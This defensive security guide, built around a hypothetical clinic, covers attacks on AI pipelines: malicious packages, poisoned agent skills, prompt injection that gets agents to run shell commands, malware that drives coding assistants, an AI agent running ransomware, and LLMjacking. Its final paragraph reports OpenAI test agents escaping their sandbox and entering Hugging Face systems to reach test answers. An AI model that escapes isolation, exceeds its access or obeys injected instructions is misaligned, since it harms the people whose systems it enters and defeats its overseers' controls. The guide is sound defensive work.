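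Attackers also reached AI development pipelines through other packages. Wired reported malware in such pipelines in July. In May, attackers in a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including version 2.4.6 of the package that the French AI company Mistral provides for calling its models. The malware in that version ran only when a program loaded the package. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never installed the package.

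### Responding to a malicious package

Larkfield's nightly build has installed version 1.107.0, and its gateway is running an infected Docker image. The team needs to find every installation, isolate the machines, preserve evidence, revoke and replace credentials, search for anything the malware left behind, and rebuild. These steps overlap, and the team should start revoking keys as soon as it knows which ones an infected machine could reach, even if it is still looking for other infected machines.

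The team should look for every installation of LiteLLM on laptops, servers and build machines, including copies installed by another package. LiteLLM's advice in March was to check the installed version with Python's package installer. On a machine with version 1.82.8, running the installer could start the malware, because the installer starts Python. It is safer to search the disk for the package's files without starting Python, or to disconnect the machine first.

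Build machines are harder to check because many exist only for one job and leave only a log. In March, LiteLLM shared a community member's scripts for searching these logs for the malicious versions. The scripts' default search period ended at 12:44 UTC. By PyPI's figures, that was about half an hour before the quarantine, and it was more than three hours before the end of the period that LiteLLM told users to check. The GitHub script also counted jobs without a readable log as having no match. Larkfield should widen the search period and list those jobs as unknown.

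Docker labels can also mislead a search. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to infected images that day. Larkfield can identify the version its gateway ran from the image's checksum, but not from a record that gives only the label "main-stable".

**Isolating machines.** The team should disconnect an infected machine from the network but leave it switched on if possible, because turning it off erases whatever is in memory. At Larkfield this takes the gateway offline, so staff have to answer patients without drafts from the model. Someone with the authority to accept that disruption must be available at any hour. LiteLLM took nearly an hour longer to remove its Docker images than PyPI took to quarantine the package, partly because it had to wake the people with access.

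Isolating a machine does not stop anyone from using keys already stolen from it. LiteLLM went further and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it trusted.

**Preserving evidence.** In its March instructions, LiteLLM told users to remove the malicious startup file immediately and mentioned preserving evidence two lines later. Larkfield should preserve the evidence first. A copy of the disk shows which credentials the malware could read, and records of outgoing connections may show whether any data left. The team also needs to copy its build and access logs to a place that the affected accounts cannot alter, because on 10 October the attacker deleted the records of the token-stealing jobs within minutes.

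Evidence also helps investigators avoid settling on the wrong explanation. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, reports that soon after the attack LiteLLM believed the attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of an exposed internal server. LiteLLM later corrected parts of its early account. A company that replaced only the GitHub token could have left the master key working.

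**Revoking and replacing credentials.** The list of credentials to replace should include every one that an infected machine could reach, even if nobody has seen the attacker use it. Cornelißen reports that the October stealer also took browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in LiteLLM's database. Willison lists the March version as also collecting command histories, which sometimes contain passwords. A search of settings files alone would miss several of these.

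| Credential | Where the malware could find it | What replacing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider keys | Gateway database, settings | Delete the old key at every provider and review its use since the infection |
| Cloud credentials | Settings files, or the cloud service that issues temporary credentials to a machine | Delete stored keys, end active sessions and look for accounts the attacker has added |
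| GitHub and publishing tokens | Build pipeline, laptops | Revoke the token itself, since a new password may leave it valid |
| SSH keys | Laptops, servers | Remove the old key from every machine that accepts it |
| Database passwords | Settings files, command histories | Change the password and close open connections |
| Browser logins | Laptops | Sign out of all sessions, then change the passwords |

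Larkfield should first revoke keys that can create other keys, such as those of a cloud administrator or GitHub owner, and the cloud and AI provider keys that attackers are likely to try within hours. It should do this immediately, even if that interrupts a service. It should put new credentials only on clean machines, because a stealer that is still running will take them too.

LiteLLM had correctly listed the master key for revocation before its failure in May. A list therefore needs a name beside every entry and a final test to confirm that the old key no longer works. Deleting an exposed key from view does not stop anyone who has already copied it from using it. After October, LiteLLM traced the tokens the attacker could have reached but decided to revoke every token in the company anyway. For an organisation of Larkfield's size, replacing everything may also be quicker than deciding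 which keys were safe.

**Searching for what the malware left behind.** Removing LiteLLM may not remove the malware. The March version installed a separate script that kept contacting the attackers' server. The malware could also spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of servers, so the search has to include servers that never had LiteLLM. After the October attack, the Korean summary advised users to delete the malicious files before installing a clean version.

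Known file names and web addresses are a reasonable place to start, but they go out of date. The startup file was called litellm_init.pth in March and cook.pth in October, and the stolen data went to different addresses, so a search for the March names would have found nothing in October. Larkfield should examine every Python startup file on the machine, along with recently added scheduled tasks and background programs.

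As with the fake Privacy Filter, the safest course is to wipe infected machines and rebuild them. Trend Micro advises clearing package installers' caches of old downloads, because a rebuild could otherwise reinstall the malicious file. The rebuild should specify an exact clean version, which in October was 1.106.2, because a pipeline set to install the "latest" version may bring back the malware or install new malware.

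Advice from a previous incident can also fail. In March the official Docker image was safe because LiteLLM built it from fixed versions of its components. A user who later switched to that image and followed the "latest" label would have received the October malware directly from LiteLLM.

### Pinning, waiting and short-lived credentials

Pinning means naming the exact version of a package to install instead of accepting the newest one. It would have protected users in both LiteLLM attacks, since the attackers published new versions and left the old ones unchanged. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. An organisation that pins only the packages it chose itself could still receive a malicious version through one of those packages.

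PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the version and checksum of every package, including those that other packages bring in. The installer rejects any file whose checksum does not match. A list of version numbers without checksums is weaker, because an attacker with a publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old release. PyPI now blocks new files on releases older than 14 days, although Larson, who works on its security, knew of no attacker who had used this method.

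Pinning software to a label does not fix the version if someone can move the label. The Trivy attackers moved 75 labels, and "main-stable" pointed to malware for two and a half hours in October. Trivy's users needed to specify the exact revision of the code, and LiteLLM's Docker users needed to specify the image's checksum.

Pinning a package also stops it from receiving security fixes. In March LiteLLM suggested pinning version 1.82.6 or earlier until it could verify a newer release. In April it disclosed a flaw in how its gateway checks keys, which affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A user who pinned 1.82.6 in March and never updated would have avoided the credential stealer but remained exposed to this flaw.

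Delaying updates is a compromise between the two risks. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore any package less than three days old. It quarantined the LiteLLM versions within three hours and the Telnyx versions in under four, so a one-day delay would have been enough. The method depends on somebody else finding the malware in the meantime, as FutureSearch and Upwind did. It also needs an exception for urgent fixes, which Dependabot and Renovate, two common update tools, make by default. LiteLLM argues that AI agents can now turn a public fix into an attack before users have upgraded, and since November it has offered fixes for the most severe flaws privately first. If that is right, waiting three days to install such a fix could be more dangerous than installing it at once. The delay set in Python's installer does not cover Docker images, so Larkfield would need a separate rule for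 its gateway.

Short-lived credentials shorten the time a stolen key is useful. After March, LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which replaces a stored publishing token with one that the pipeline obtains for each release and that expires soon after. This would have made the March attack harder, because the attackers would have had to use a token almost as soon as they stole it. It did not stop the October attack, because the attacker ran the trusted pipeline. Time limits on the other keys would have helped more. The master key had been public for over four months when the attacker used it, and the attacker held the GitHub owner's token for eleven days before the malicious release.

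Short-lived cloud credentials would help Larkfield mainly after it had removed the malware. The October stealer took stored credentials and also fetched an infected machine's temporary ones from the cloud, which it could do again every time Python started.

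## Protecting AI agents and the tools they install

An engineer chooses Larkfield's models and packages, but its agent can add new tools with less supervision. Many agents accept skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, for doing a particular job. Agents can also connect to tool servers, which are programs that give them access to databases, calendars or messaging services. An agent can run malicious code without installing anything if it reads hostile instructions and has permission to carry them out.

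### How an agent comes to run malicious code

Suppose Larkfield's agent runs on OpenClaw, and a receptionist who wants it to read the clinics' Google calendars searches ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills. In early 2026, the search could have returned one of 17 fake Google Workspace skills that the security company Koi (2026) found there. Skills in this campaign had professional-looking instructions, but a "Prerequisites" section told users to install something else first. On Windows, it was a program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not open. On a Mac, it was a script to paste into the terminal, and the script installed a credential stealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

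The receptionist could have stopped the attack by refusing to run a program from a stranger. If the agent had followed the instructions on its own, the last chance to stop it would have been a request for permission to run the download. Some skills gave users no such chance. Two fake tools for Polymarket, a betting site, contained working search code with one extra command about 180 lines in, which gave the attacker control of the machine whenever a search ran. Only reading the code or blocking the connection could have prevented this.

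Connecting a tool server can also run code. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to other software, and a server's settings may include the command that starts it. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Target AI Infrastructure With RCE, Prompt Injection and API Key Theft* (2026) describes how attackers targeted decoy systems that Wiz ran for 90 days. They used a flaw in LiteLLM's connection test to submit settings for a fake tool server. The command in those settings launched a cryptocurrency miner, while the test returned a believable reply.

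If Larkfield's gateway had this flaw and outsiders could reach it, they could attack without any employee being asked to approve anything. Larkfield would have had to prevent the attack earlier, by keeping the gateway off the internet or installing the fix in time. By contrast, an employee who deliberately adds a tool server can at least read the command before running it.

Hostile text can reach an agent through a legitimate skill. In an example from Snyk (2026), an attacker posts instructions on a public forum, and a user later asks an agent to read that forum. The skill fetches the page, and the agent treats the attacker's text as a command. If the agent has shell access, it can then download and run malware with its own permissions. Because the user made an ordinary request, the only warning might be a prompt to approve the command. Whoever set up the agent could also have stopped the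 attack by not giving shell access to an agent that reads public pages.

Real attackers also tried this on the Wiz decoys, sending text with commands for agents to run. Some of the decoys ended up running cryptocurrency miners, but no company lost anything in these cases.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early February 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish skills on the ClawHub registry without a security review. Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry, with an OpenClaw agent doing part of the work and a researcher checking every finding. It found 341 malicious skills, or 11.9%, and traced 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, just under 8%.

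Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from two registries, ClawHub and skills.sh, as of 5 February. Its reviewers confirmed that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. The scan found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills (36.8%) and a critical flaw in 534 (13.4% of all those scanned). A flaw could be a password left in a file, or that the skill reads public web pages, which makes prompt injection possible. Snyk's headline wrongly describes all 1,467 as malicious. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives ClawHub a "malicious-skill rate" of 36.8%, which appears to be the same mistake.

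The gap between Koi's 11.9% and Snyk's 1.9% probably comes more from how the two firms checked skills than from differences in the skills. Snyk's reviewers looked at hundreds of skills, not all 3,984, so their count of 76 malicious skills is best read as a minimum. Snyk's scanner also found suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, which may include many that Koi counted as malicious.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February Antiy, a Chinese security company, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. Koi's later total was lower, at 824, perhaps because the two companies treated removed or republished skills differently. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that two accounts had published 81% of 703 malicious skills collected from public registries and sharing sites, and that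 86.3% of the 703 used a fake prerequisite. A high percentage of malicious skills can therefore mean that a few people uploaded the same attack hundreds of times.

Studies of other registries found much lower rates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January. Their automated checks marked 4,287 as suspicious, and the team ran each one in an isolated environment with fake credentials. They then reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously there and confirmed 157 as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) covers 150,108 skills in seven registries, including ClawHub. Its detector flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious.

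| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Flagged or flawed, including the malicious ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | No separate count |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | No separate count |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 | 1,467 |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 in two other registries | 157 | 4,287 |
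| *MalSkills* | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 | 620 |

These figures for ClawHub are all out of date. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the number of skills on ClawHub nearly doubled between March and June, from 33,399 to 65,175.

### Malware that uses the victim's AI tools

The malicious Nx packages mentioned earlier reached victims in August 2025. They searched for three coding assistants, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any they found, with permission requests switched off. They then prompted the assistant to list files likely to contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets.

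Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that about half the victims had at least one of the assistants installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Wiz links some refusals to a version of the prompt that called the search an authorised security test. Almost a quarter of Gemini's searches failed because of its default limits on which folders it could read. The assistants helped steal data in under a quarter of cases, and Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 stolen files. The attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000 valid secrets, mostly because ordinary code in the same malware collected tokens directly. Assistants have become more capable since then, so a similar attack might find more today.

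Malware can also target the assistants' own credentials. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that attackers hijacked a package from the password manager Bitwarden for 90 minutes in April 2026 and used it to search for credentials from AI coding tools.

Attackers can also hide their communications with malware in traffic to AI services. In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) investigated an intrusion in which the attackers had been inside a victim's network for several months. One of their tools, SesameOp, was a backdoor in the ordinary software sense. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI service for building custom assistants, and the malware collected them, ran them on the victim's machine and posted back encrypted results. No AI model was involved. OpenAI disabled the account and key that it believed the attackers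 had used.

Akamai found malware that only imitated AI traffic. It sent requests to a server the attacker controlled, at an address that looked like a chat model's. The requests did not specify a model or contain any conversation, which made them easier to tell from genuine ones.

Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which a program used the public web versions of Grok and Microsoft Copilot to relay messages. The assistant fetched a web page controlled by the researchers and returned a command hidden in it. The method needed no account, so the provider would have had no account or key to disable. Check Point reported the problem to Microsoft and to xAI, which makes Grok.

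Some malware contains text aimed at the AI systems that analyse it. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that puts such text at the start of a file. A poorly designed scanner might refuse to continue, or reach a verdict before it got to the malicious code, but conventional detection rules still worked. An earlier sample, described in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), contained text telling AI models to ignore their previous instructions. It failed against some of them and may have been only an experiment. If Larkfield uses a model to check files, it should treat a refusal as an unfinished scan and also run an ordinary scanner.

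Prompt injections can, in principle, spread by themselves. The injected text includes an instruction to copy it into the messages an agent writes, and any agent that reads those messages may do the same. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this with a prompt they named Morris II, on email assistants they set up for the purpose. Larkfield's agent would be well suited to spreading such a prompt, since it reads email from strangers and sends replies. *SoK* raises the possibility of a slower spread, in which an agent that writes its own skills uses a malicious skill as a template.

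### Choosing what the agent may install

Larkfield can limit its agent to a list of approved skills and tool servers. How well this protects the agent depends on how carefully each entry is checked, and a pass from ClawHub is not enough. After the February discoveries, ClawHub began scanning skills with its own scanner and with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, still found five harmful skills available between February and May. Two used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc to deliver credential stealers. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

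Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's three scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers with security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and settled their disagreements afterwards. The scanners individually flagged 22%, 25% and 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention. The reviewers also had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. A concern did not necessarily mean a skill was malicious. The estimates apply only to the pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly.

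Scanners detect malicious code better than malicious instructions. Guo and colleagues tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they had generated and then run to confirm that the attack worked. The strongest tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks in code but did far worse on prompt injection. VirusTotal rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when the researchers counted only skills found in real registries. Most of those skills used the same trick, so a vendor's high score on known ClawHub malware is weak evidence that its product will catch a different attack.

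Rejecting everything a scanner flags would rule out many harmless skills. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, report that ClawHub marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious in March. They took skills from other sources that two scanners had flagged and compared each with its GitHub project. Only 15 of 2,887 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The true share could be higher, because an attacker can build a convincing project around a malicious skill, and the sample left out ClawHub. The comparison cost about one US cent per skill.

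Larkfield probably needs only a few skills, so an engineer can read each of them in full. The engineer should reject any skill that fetches new instructions while it runs. One of Unit 42's five, a financial adviser called money-radar, downloaded its recommendations from the publisher's server every time it ran, so the publisher could change them after someone had approved the skill. Larkfield should also install skills from its own copies. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that depended on seven abandoned GitHub projects, whose addresses an attacker could have taken over.

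The main cost is delay, since staff have to wait for an engineer before trying a new tool.

### Limiting what the agent can do

**Minimal permissions** reduce the damage when a bad tool or a hostile message gets through. In the Nx attack, Gemini's folder limits blocked searches that the model had not refused. The limits would also block legitimate work in other folders, and they did not stop the malware's ordinary code from stealing tokens.

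How much an agent loses when its access is restricted depends heavily on its job. Xiong and Zhang found signs of shell commands in 58% of the ClawHub skills they could read, and signs of network access in 57%. They identified these by matching text, so some of those skills may not need the access, but a general-purpose agent without a shell could be unable to use a large part of the registry. Larkfield's agent would lose little, because it needs only the inbox, the appointment system and a way to send replies. It could also work without permission to export patient lists or read the whole message archive.

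Fixed sequences of steps can restrict an agent further. *SoK* argues that prompt injection has less opportunity to succeed when software enforces the order, for example by requiring a test before every release. Larkfield could have ordinary software check each reply for unfamiliar payment links before it is sent. Staff would then have to handle the occasional legitimate link that the software did not recognise.

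**Isolation** protects employees' files and keys by running the agent on a separate machine or in a restricted environment called a container, as when an engineer loads an untrusted model. Liu and colleagues used containers to detect malicious skills, so their results do not show how well isolation protects an agent at work. Each of their runs lasted at most 60 seconds, so malware could avoid detection by waiting longer.

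Isolation gives less protection to the systems an agent has to use. Larkfield's agent needs access to the inbox and the appointments wherever it runs, so an injected instruction could still make it send one patient's details to another patient. Isolation also makes an agent less useful for jobs that involve files on an employee's computer, though Larkfield's agent doesn't do any of these.

**Approval before risky actions** lets a person stop an agent before it does damage. In the Nx attack, some attempts to use Claude failed because Claude would not run with permission requests switched off until the user approved. Administrators should therefore prevent other programs from switching those requests off. Software outside the model should make the requests, because attackers can inject text telling an agent to ignore security warnings, as Snyk describes.

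A person can still approve the wrong thing. ClawHavoc depended partly on people pasting the attacker's script into a terminal themselves, and an approval request that showed only "install prerequisite" would not have helped them much. A useful request shows the exact command, where the download comes from and which data will be sent out. Every request takes someone's time, and people will probably ignore them if there are too many, as with scanner warnings. Larkfield could require approval for installing software, running commands and emailing anyone who isn't a patient, but let the agent look up appointments without it.

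**Activity logs** can shorten an attack and show what the agent did, but they do not prevent one. Microsoft recommends checking which programs on each machine connect to OpenAI. At Larkfield only the gateway should connect, so a connection from a receptionist's computer would be worth investigating even though the address is genuine. A list of permitted addresses would have missed SesameOp at any company that allows connections to OpenAI. Unit 42 suggests comparing a skill's connections with those its documentation mentions.

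Logs can also miss activity outside the company's systems. The Nx malware published stolen data through victims' personal GitHub accounts, which their employers did not monitor. Wiz contacted more than 50 affected organisations, and the vast majority had not known about the attack. Logging barely reduces the agent's usefulness, but Larkfield's logs would contain patients' messages, so they would need the same protection as the inbox.

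As with a malicious package, deleting a skill that has already run may not be enough. Unit 42 describes skills that set up scheduled tasks, which kept contacting the attacker after the user had removed the skill. Snyk also advises checking an agent's long-term memory files, because a malicious skill can leave instructions there. Larkfield can otherwise follow the same steps as for a malicious package, including replacing every credential the agent could reach. It should save the memory files as evidence and should not restore them to the rebuilt agent until someone has read them.

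## Protecting AI servers from ransomware and theft of computing power

Attackers can break into an internet-facing AI server without waiting for someone at Larkfield to download a model, install a package or approve a command. They may want the files or keys stored on the server, or just the use of its processors.

### Why AI servers are easy to break into

Suppose a Larkfield engineer sets up Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications around language models, to test a new way of sorting patients' messages. The test goes well, staff start to rely on it, and the server stays on the public internet. Teams often put Langflow online quickly and without network controls, according to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Sysdig. The servers also tend to hold keys for AI providers and cloud accounts, which Langflow needs to connect to other services.

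Langflow versions before 1.3.0 had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-3248. A function meant to check users' Python code could also run it without requiring a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run a program there. The developers fixed the flaw in 2025, and in May of that year the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are using. Many owners never updated. The security company TrendAI ran decoy Langflow servers from May 2025 to July 2026 and recorded 1,180 attempts to attack this function, an average of two to three a day.

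Organisations need to keep updating Langflow. Sysdig recommends version 1.3.0 or later, but CISA has since listed two more Langflow flaws, so The Hacker News (2026) advises installing 1.9.1 or a current supported release. Sysdig saw attackers try to exploit one of the newer flaws, CVE-2026-33017, within 20 hours of its announcement. Nobody had published a working attack by then, so the attackers had built their own from the description. The three-day delay that helps against malicious packages would be far too long for these updates.

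Ray is a framework that spreads large computing jobs over many machines. For years, it accepted jobs by design from anyone who could reach its control page. Its developer, Anyscale, argued that this was not a flaw, because Ray was meant to run only inside a trusted network. An owner who installed every update could therefore still have left a Ray cluster open to strangers.

### JADEPUFFER's two attacks

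In late June 2026 an attacker that Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER used the 2025 flaw to enter a Langflow server. An AI agent carried out most of the attack. It searched the server for credentials, copied Langflow's own database and found a file store that still had its default password. The store held application data, backups and machine-learning files, and the agent took a file of credentials from it. The agent also added a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

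The agent then attacked a second server, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software. It logged in to the database as the administrator, using a password whose origin Sysdig never found. It encrypted all 1,342 settings in Nacos, deleted the originals and left a note demanding Bitcoin. It then began deleting whole databases.

Paying would not have brought the settings back, because the agent's script generated a random key, printed it once and neither saved it nor sent it anywhere. Victims of a similar script might still recover the key by searching any logs of its output. The payment address belongs to a working wallet, but it also appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. According to a comment in the agent's code, the agent had already backed up the data to another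 server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

Sysdig has good evidence that a model was running the attack. The code was full of comments explaining why each target was worth attacking, which people rarely write in throwaway commands. When a login to a newly created account failed, the agent identified a likely cause and issued a detailed correction 31 seconds later. It sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code. Clark calls this the first documented ransomware operation that a model ran from end to end. But he also told CyberScoop, for its article *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a person had chosen the victim and set up the attacker's servers.

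After Sysdig published its findings in early July, JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server with a new program, ENCFORGE. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, describes it as ransomware built for AI systems. It looks for about 180 file types, including weights in the safetensors, GGUF and pickle formats, training data, and the indexes that AI applications use to search documents by meaning. Its help text shows how to add more types, using a fine-tuning format as the example. The common malware databases that Sysdig checked did not recognise the program. The ransom note gave the same email address as in June, which is the strongest link between the two attacks.

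The agent's first attempt to download ENCFORGE failed. Langflow was running in a container, but the container had access to the Docker socket, which controls the software that runs containers. A program with that access can start a new container with full control of the machine. In about five and a half minutes, the agent wrote and corrected a series of scripts to do this, and the last one included the command to start encrypting.

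### Did anyone lose a model?

Clark does not say whether the Langflow server belonged to a company or was a decoy that Sysdig set up to study attackers. SecurityWeek's *Agentic AI Used to Conduct Ransomware Attack via Langflow* describes it as an organisation's server, but several details in Clark's account suggest it was a decoy.

He writes that the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail", where Sysdig logged it as a captured item. He also counts the agent's response to "planted" text as evidence that a language model was reading it. Companies do not normally plant messages for intruders. Sysdig had already published a report on the first break-in when JADEPUFFER came back, but the server still had the same vulnerability. Sysdig again recorded the commands in detail. It had also set up decoy Langflow servers earlier in 2026, when CVE-2026-33017 was made public. None of this is proof,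 but a decoy seems by far the most likely explanation.

The database server was probably a real victim. Clark calls it a separate production server and removes identifying words from the names of its databases. If Sysdig had built the server itself, it would presumably also have known where the administrator's password came from.

ENCFORGE may not have run. The final script was supposed to copy the program out of a container, but the only download that Clark describes had failed. Sysdig got its own copy from the attacker's server. The script ended by counting the encrypted files, but Sysdig has not published the count. On this evidence, one organisation lost settings and databases in June, and nobody is known to have lost a model to ENCFORGE in July. Another attacker could still use the program on a server with valuable files.

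### Can an encrypted model be restored?

Organisations can restore encrypted model files from a backup, because weights are stored in ordinary files and an exact copy works as well as the original. Clark writes that these files "cannot be restored", but later in the same report he explains what happens when an organisation restores them from a backup.

His better argument is that restoring a backup loses any training done since it was made, which is a serious problem for a model still in training. A finished model does not usually change while people use it, so a copy Larkfield made on the day it finished fine-tuning would still be current a year later. The clinics' appointment database changes every few minutes, so it is harder to back up than the model. Models are also rarely too large to back up. One with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes and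 fits on a cheap memory stick.

An organisation without a backup is unlikely to recover files encrypted by ENCFORGE. The program encrypts files with a secret key that it generates for each run, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only the attacker's matching private key can decrypt it. The backup company Druva considers recovery without the private key infeasible. Druva has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the encryption methods are standard and sound.

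An investigator should still check for mistakes in how the attacker used encryption. ENCFORGE uses AES in counter mode, which generates a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the file. If a program reuses the same stream for two files, someone who has the original of one can work out the stream and decrypt the matching parts of the other. AI companies are better placed than most victims to try this, because they can often download a public model again. Using a different starting value for each file prevents the problem, and Sysdig's analysis gives no indication that ENCFORGE reuses streams.

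ENCFORGE also encrypts only selected parts of each file to save time, so some records in a large dataset might survive. A model with gaps in its weights is less likely to be useful, though an engineer might be able to retrain it from the surviving weights. Larkfield has a better chance of recovering the model if another machine has already loaded it and still has the weights in memory. ENCFORGE stops programs that are using its target files only on the machine it is attacking, so Larkfield should check its other servers before anyone restarts them.

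If none of this works, the company has to train the model again. Larkfield could download its base model and repeat the fine-tuning if it still had the patients' messages and staff answers. Sysdig puts the cost of rebuilding a business's fine-tuned model at $75,000 to $500,000. An attacker who encrypts both the weights and the only copy of the training data does much more harm than one who encrypts only the weights.

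### Mining on other people's machines

Unlike ransomware attackers, who announce themselves, people who steal computing power try to stay unnoticed. The first large campaign against Ray clusters had been going on for about seven months when the security company Oligo described it in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. The attackers submitted their own jobs to exposed clusters, installed cryptocurrency miners and stole credentials for databases and AI services.

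In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which hijacked clusters looked for other exposed clusters and infected them. The malware kept its processor use to around 60% so that the machines would not look overloaded, and it shut down rival miners. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, but the number infected may have been far smaller.

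The cost of mining to the victim depends on how it pays for its machines. If Larkfield rents a fixed number of GPUs by the month, a miner slows training but does not change the rent. If its cluster adds machines automatically when it is busy, the miner can also increase the bill. In either case, the intruder may be able to read the training data, so Larkfield should replace the keys on those machines and check what data left them.

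### From a stolen key to the victim's bill

LLMjacking is harder to spot from inside the company, because the attacker no longer needs the victim's machines. The theft can start on the same exposed servers. VPNCentral's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* describes an intruder who used CVE-2026-33017 to take Amazon cloud keys from a Langflow server. The intruder sent a harmless request to confirm that the keys worked, then used them to query several Amazon services, including Bedrock, through which Amazon's customers run models from various companies. VPNCentral takes this as a sign that the attacker wanted to use the models without paying. That is plausible, but the intruder also tried the keys on storage and computing services, so may have been looking for anything of value.

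An attacker with a working key can use the models or sell access to them, as did the criminal group that Google's researchers watched. Sellers can put a relay server between the buyers and the stolen keys, so that buyers never see a key and the seller can replace one that stops working. The provider charges the account that owns the key for the tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Clark adds that an attacker can use stolen access to run the attacking agent itself, which would bring the cost of an operation like JADEPUFFER's close to zero.

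A widely quoted figure for what this theft costs a victim is $46,000 a day. Sysdig calculated it as a worst case in 2024, when it coined the word LLMjacking, and did not take it from an actual bill. It assumed that an attacker used Anthropic's Claude 2 on Amazon Bedrock at the maximum permitted rate of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of the four regions where Amazon offered the model, or 2.88 billion tokens a day. The model cost $8 per million tokens read and $24 per million written. Sysdig used the average, $16, which gives $46,080.

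The average assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. Long conversations usually have far more input, because the whole exchange so far goes back to the model with every message. If 90% of the tokens were input, the same traffic would cost about $27,600. Sysdig also assumed that the attacker had enough buyers to keep four regions busy day and night. The cost could also be higher, because some newer models cost more per token and a large customer may have a much higher limit. Claude 2 is long out of date. The method is more useful than the figure, because any organisation can put in its own limits and prices to find the most that a thief could spend in its name.

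The loss depends as much on how long the thief can use the key as on the rate of spending. At Sysdig's maximum rate, a key stolen at 6 pm on Friday and cancelled at 8 am on Monday would cost about $119,000. A thief who spent at a tenth of that rate would run up about $12,000 over the same weekend, but might go unnoticed for longer.

### What to do first

Larkfield should first find out which of its AI services are accessible from the internet. A scan from outside the company will find servers that its engineers have forgotten. Langflow, Ray and the gateway's administration pages should accept connections only from Larkfield's own network, and none should have a default password. These measures cost little and would have stopped the break-ins through Langflow described here, whichever version the server was running. Larkfield should then install updates, starting with any services that must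 stay public.

Updating a server does not cancel keys an intruder has already taken. If a server was both vulnerable and open to the internet, Larkfield should treat it as infected and follow the same steps as for a malicious package.

**Limiting what the application can reach** reduces the damage from the next flaw. Langflow does not need to create containers, so Larkfield should remove its access to the Docker socket. Larkfield should also block outgoing connections the application does not need, which would make it harder for an intruder to download tools or attack a database elsewhere. Sysdig advises moving keys from the application's settings to a separate secrets manager. This helps only partly, because an intruder who controls the application can request any key the application can, so each key should grant as little access as possible.

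Clark also recommends denying the web application read access to the folders of weights and training data. That protects them from theft, but write access matters more for ransomware. A server that answers patients needs to read its model but never needs to change it, so Larkfield can give it read-only access. The storage system has to enforce this restriction, because an intruder with full control of a machine can override the permissions set on that machine.

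The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that isolation can fail in unforeseen ways. McKerchar explains in *When the attacker is an AI agent* that the intruder was an OpenAI test agent. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards on two of its newer models to measure how well they could hack. The models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of their isolated environment, then combined stolen credentials with other flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems, where the answers to the test were stored. Hugging Face could not have installed an update for a flaw that nobody had reported, but credentials that gave access to fewer systems might have stopped the models sooner.

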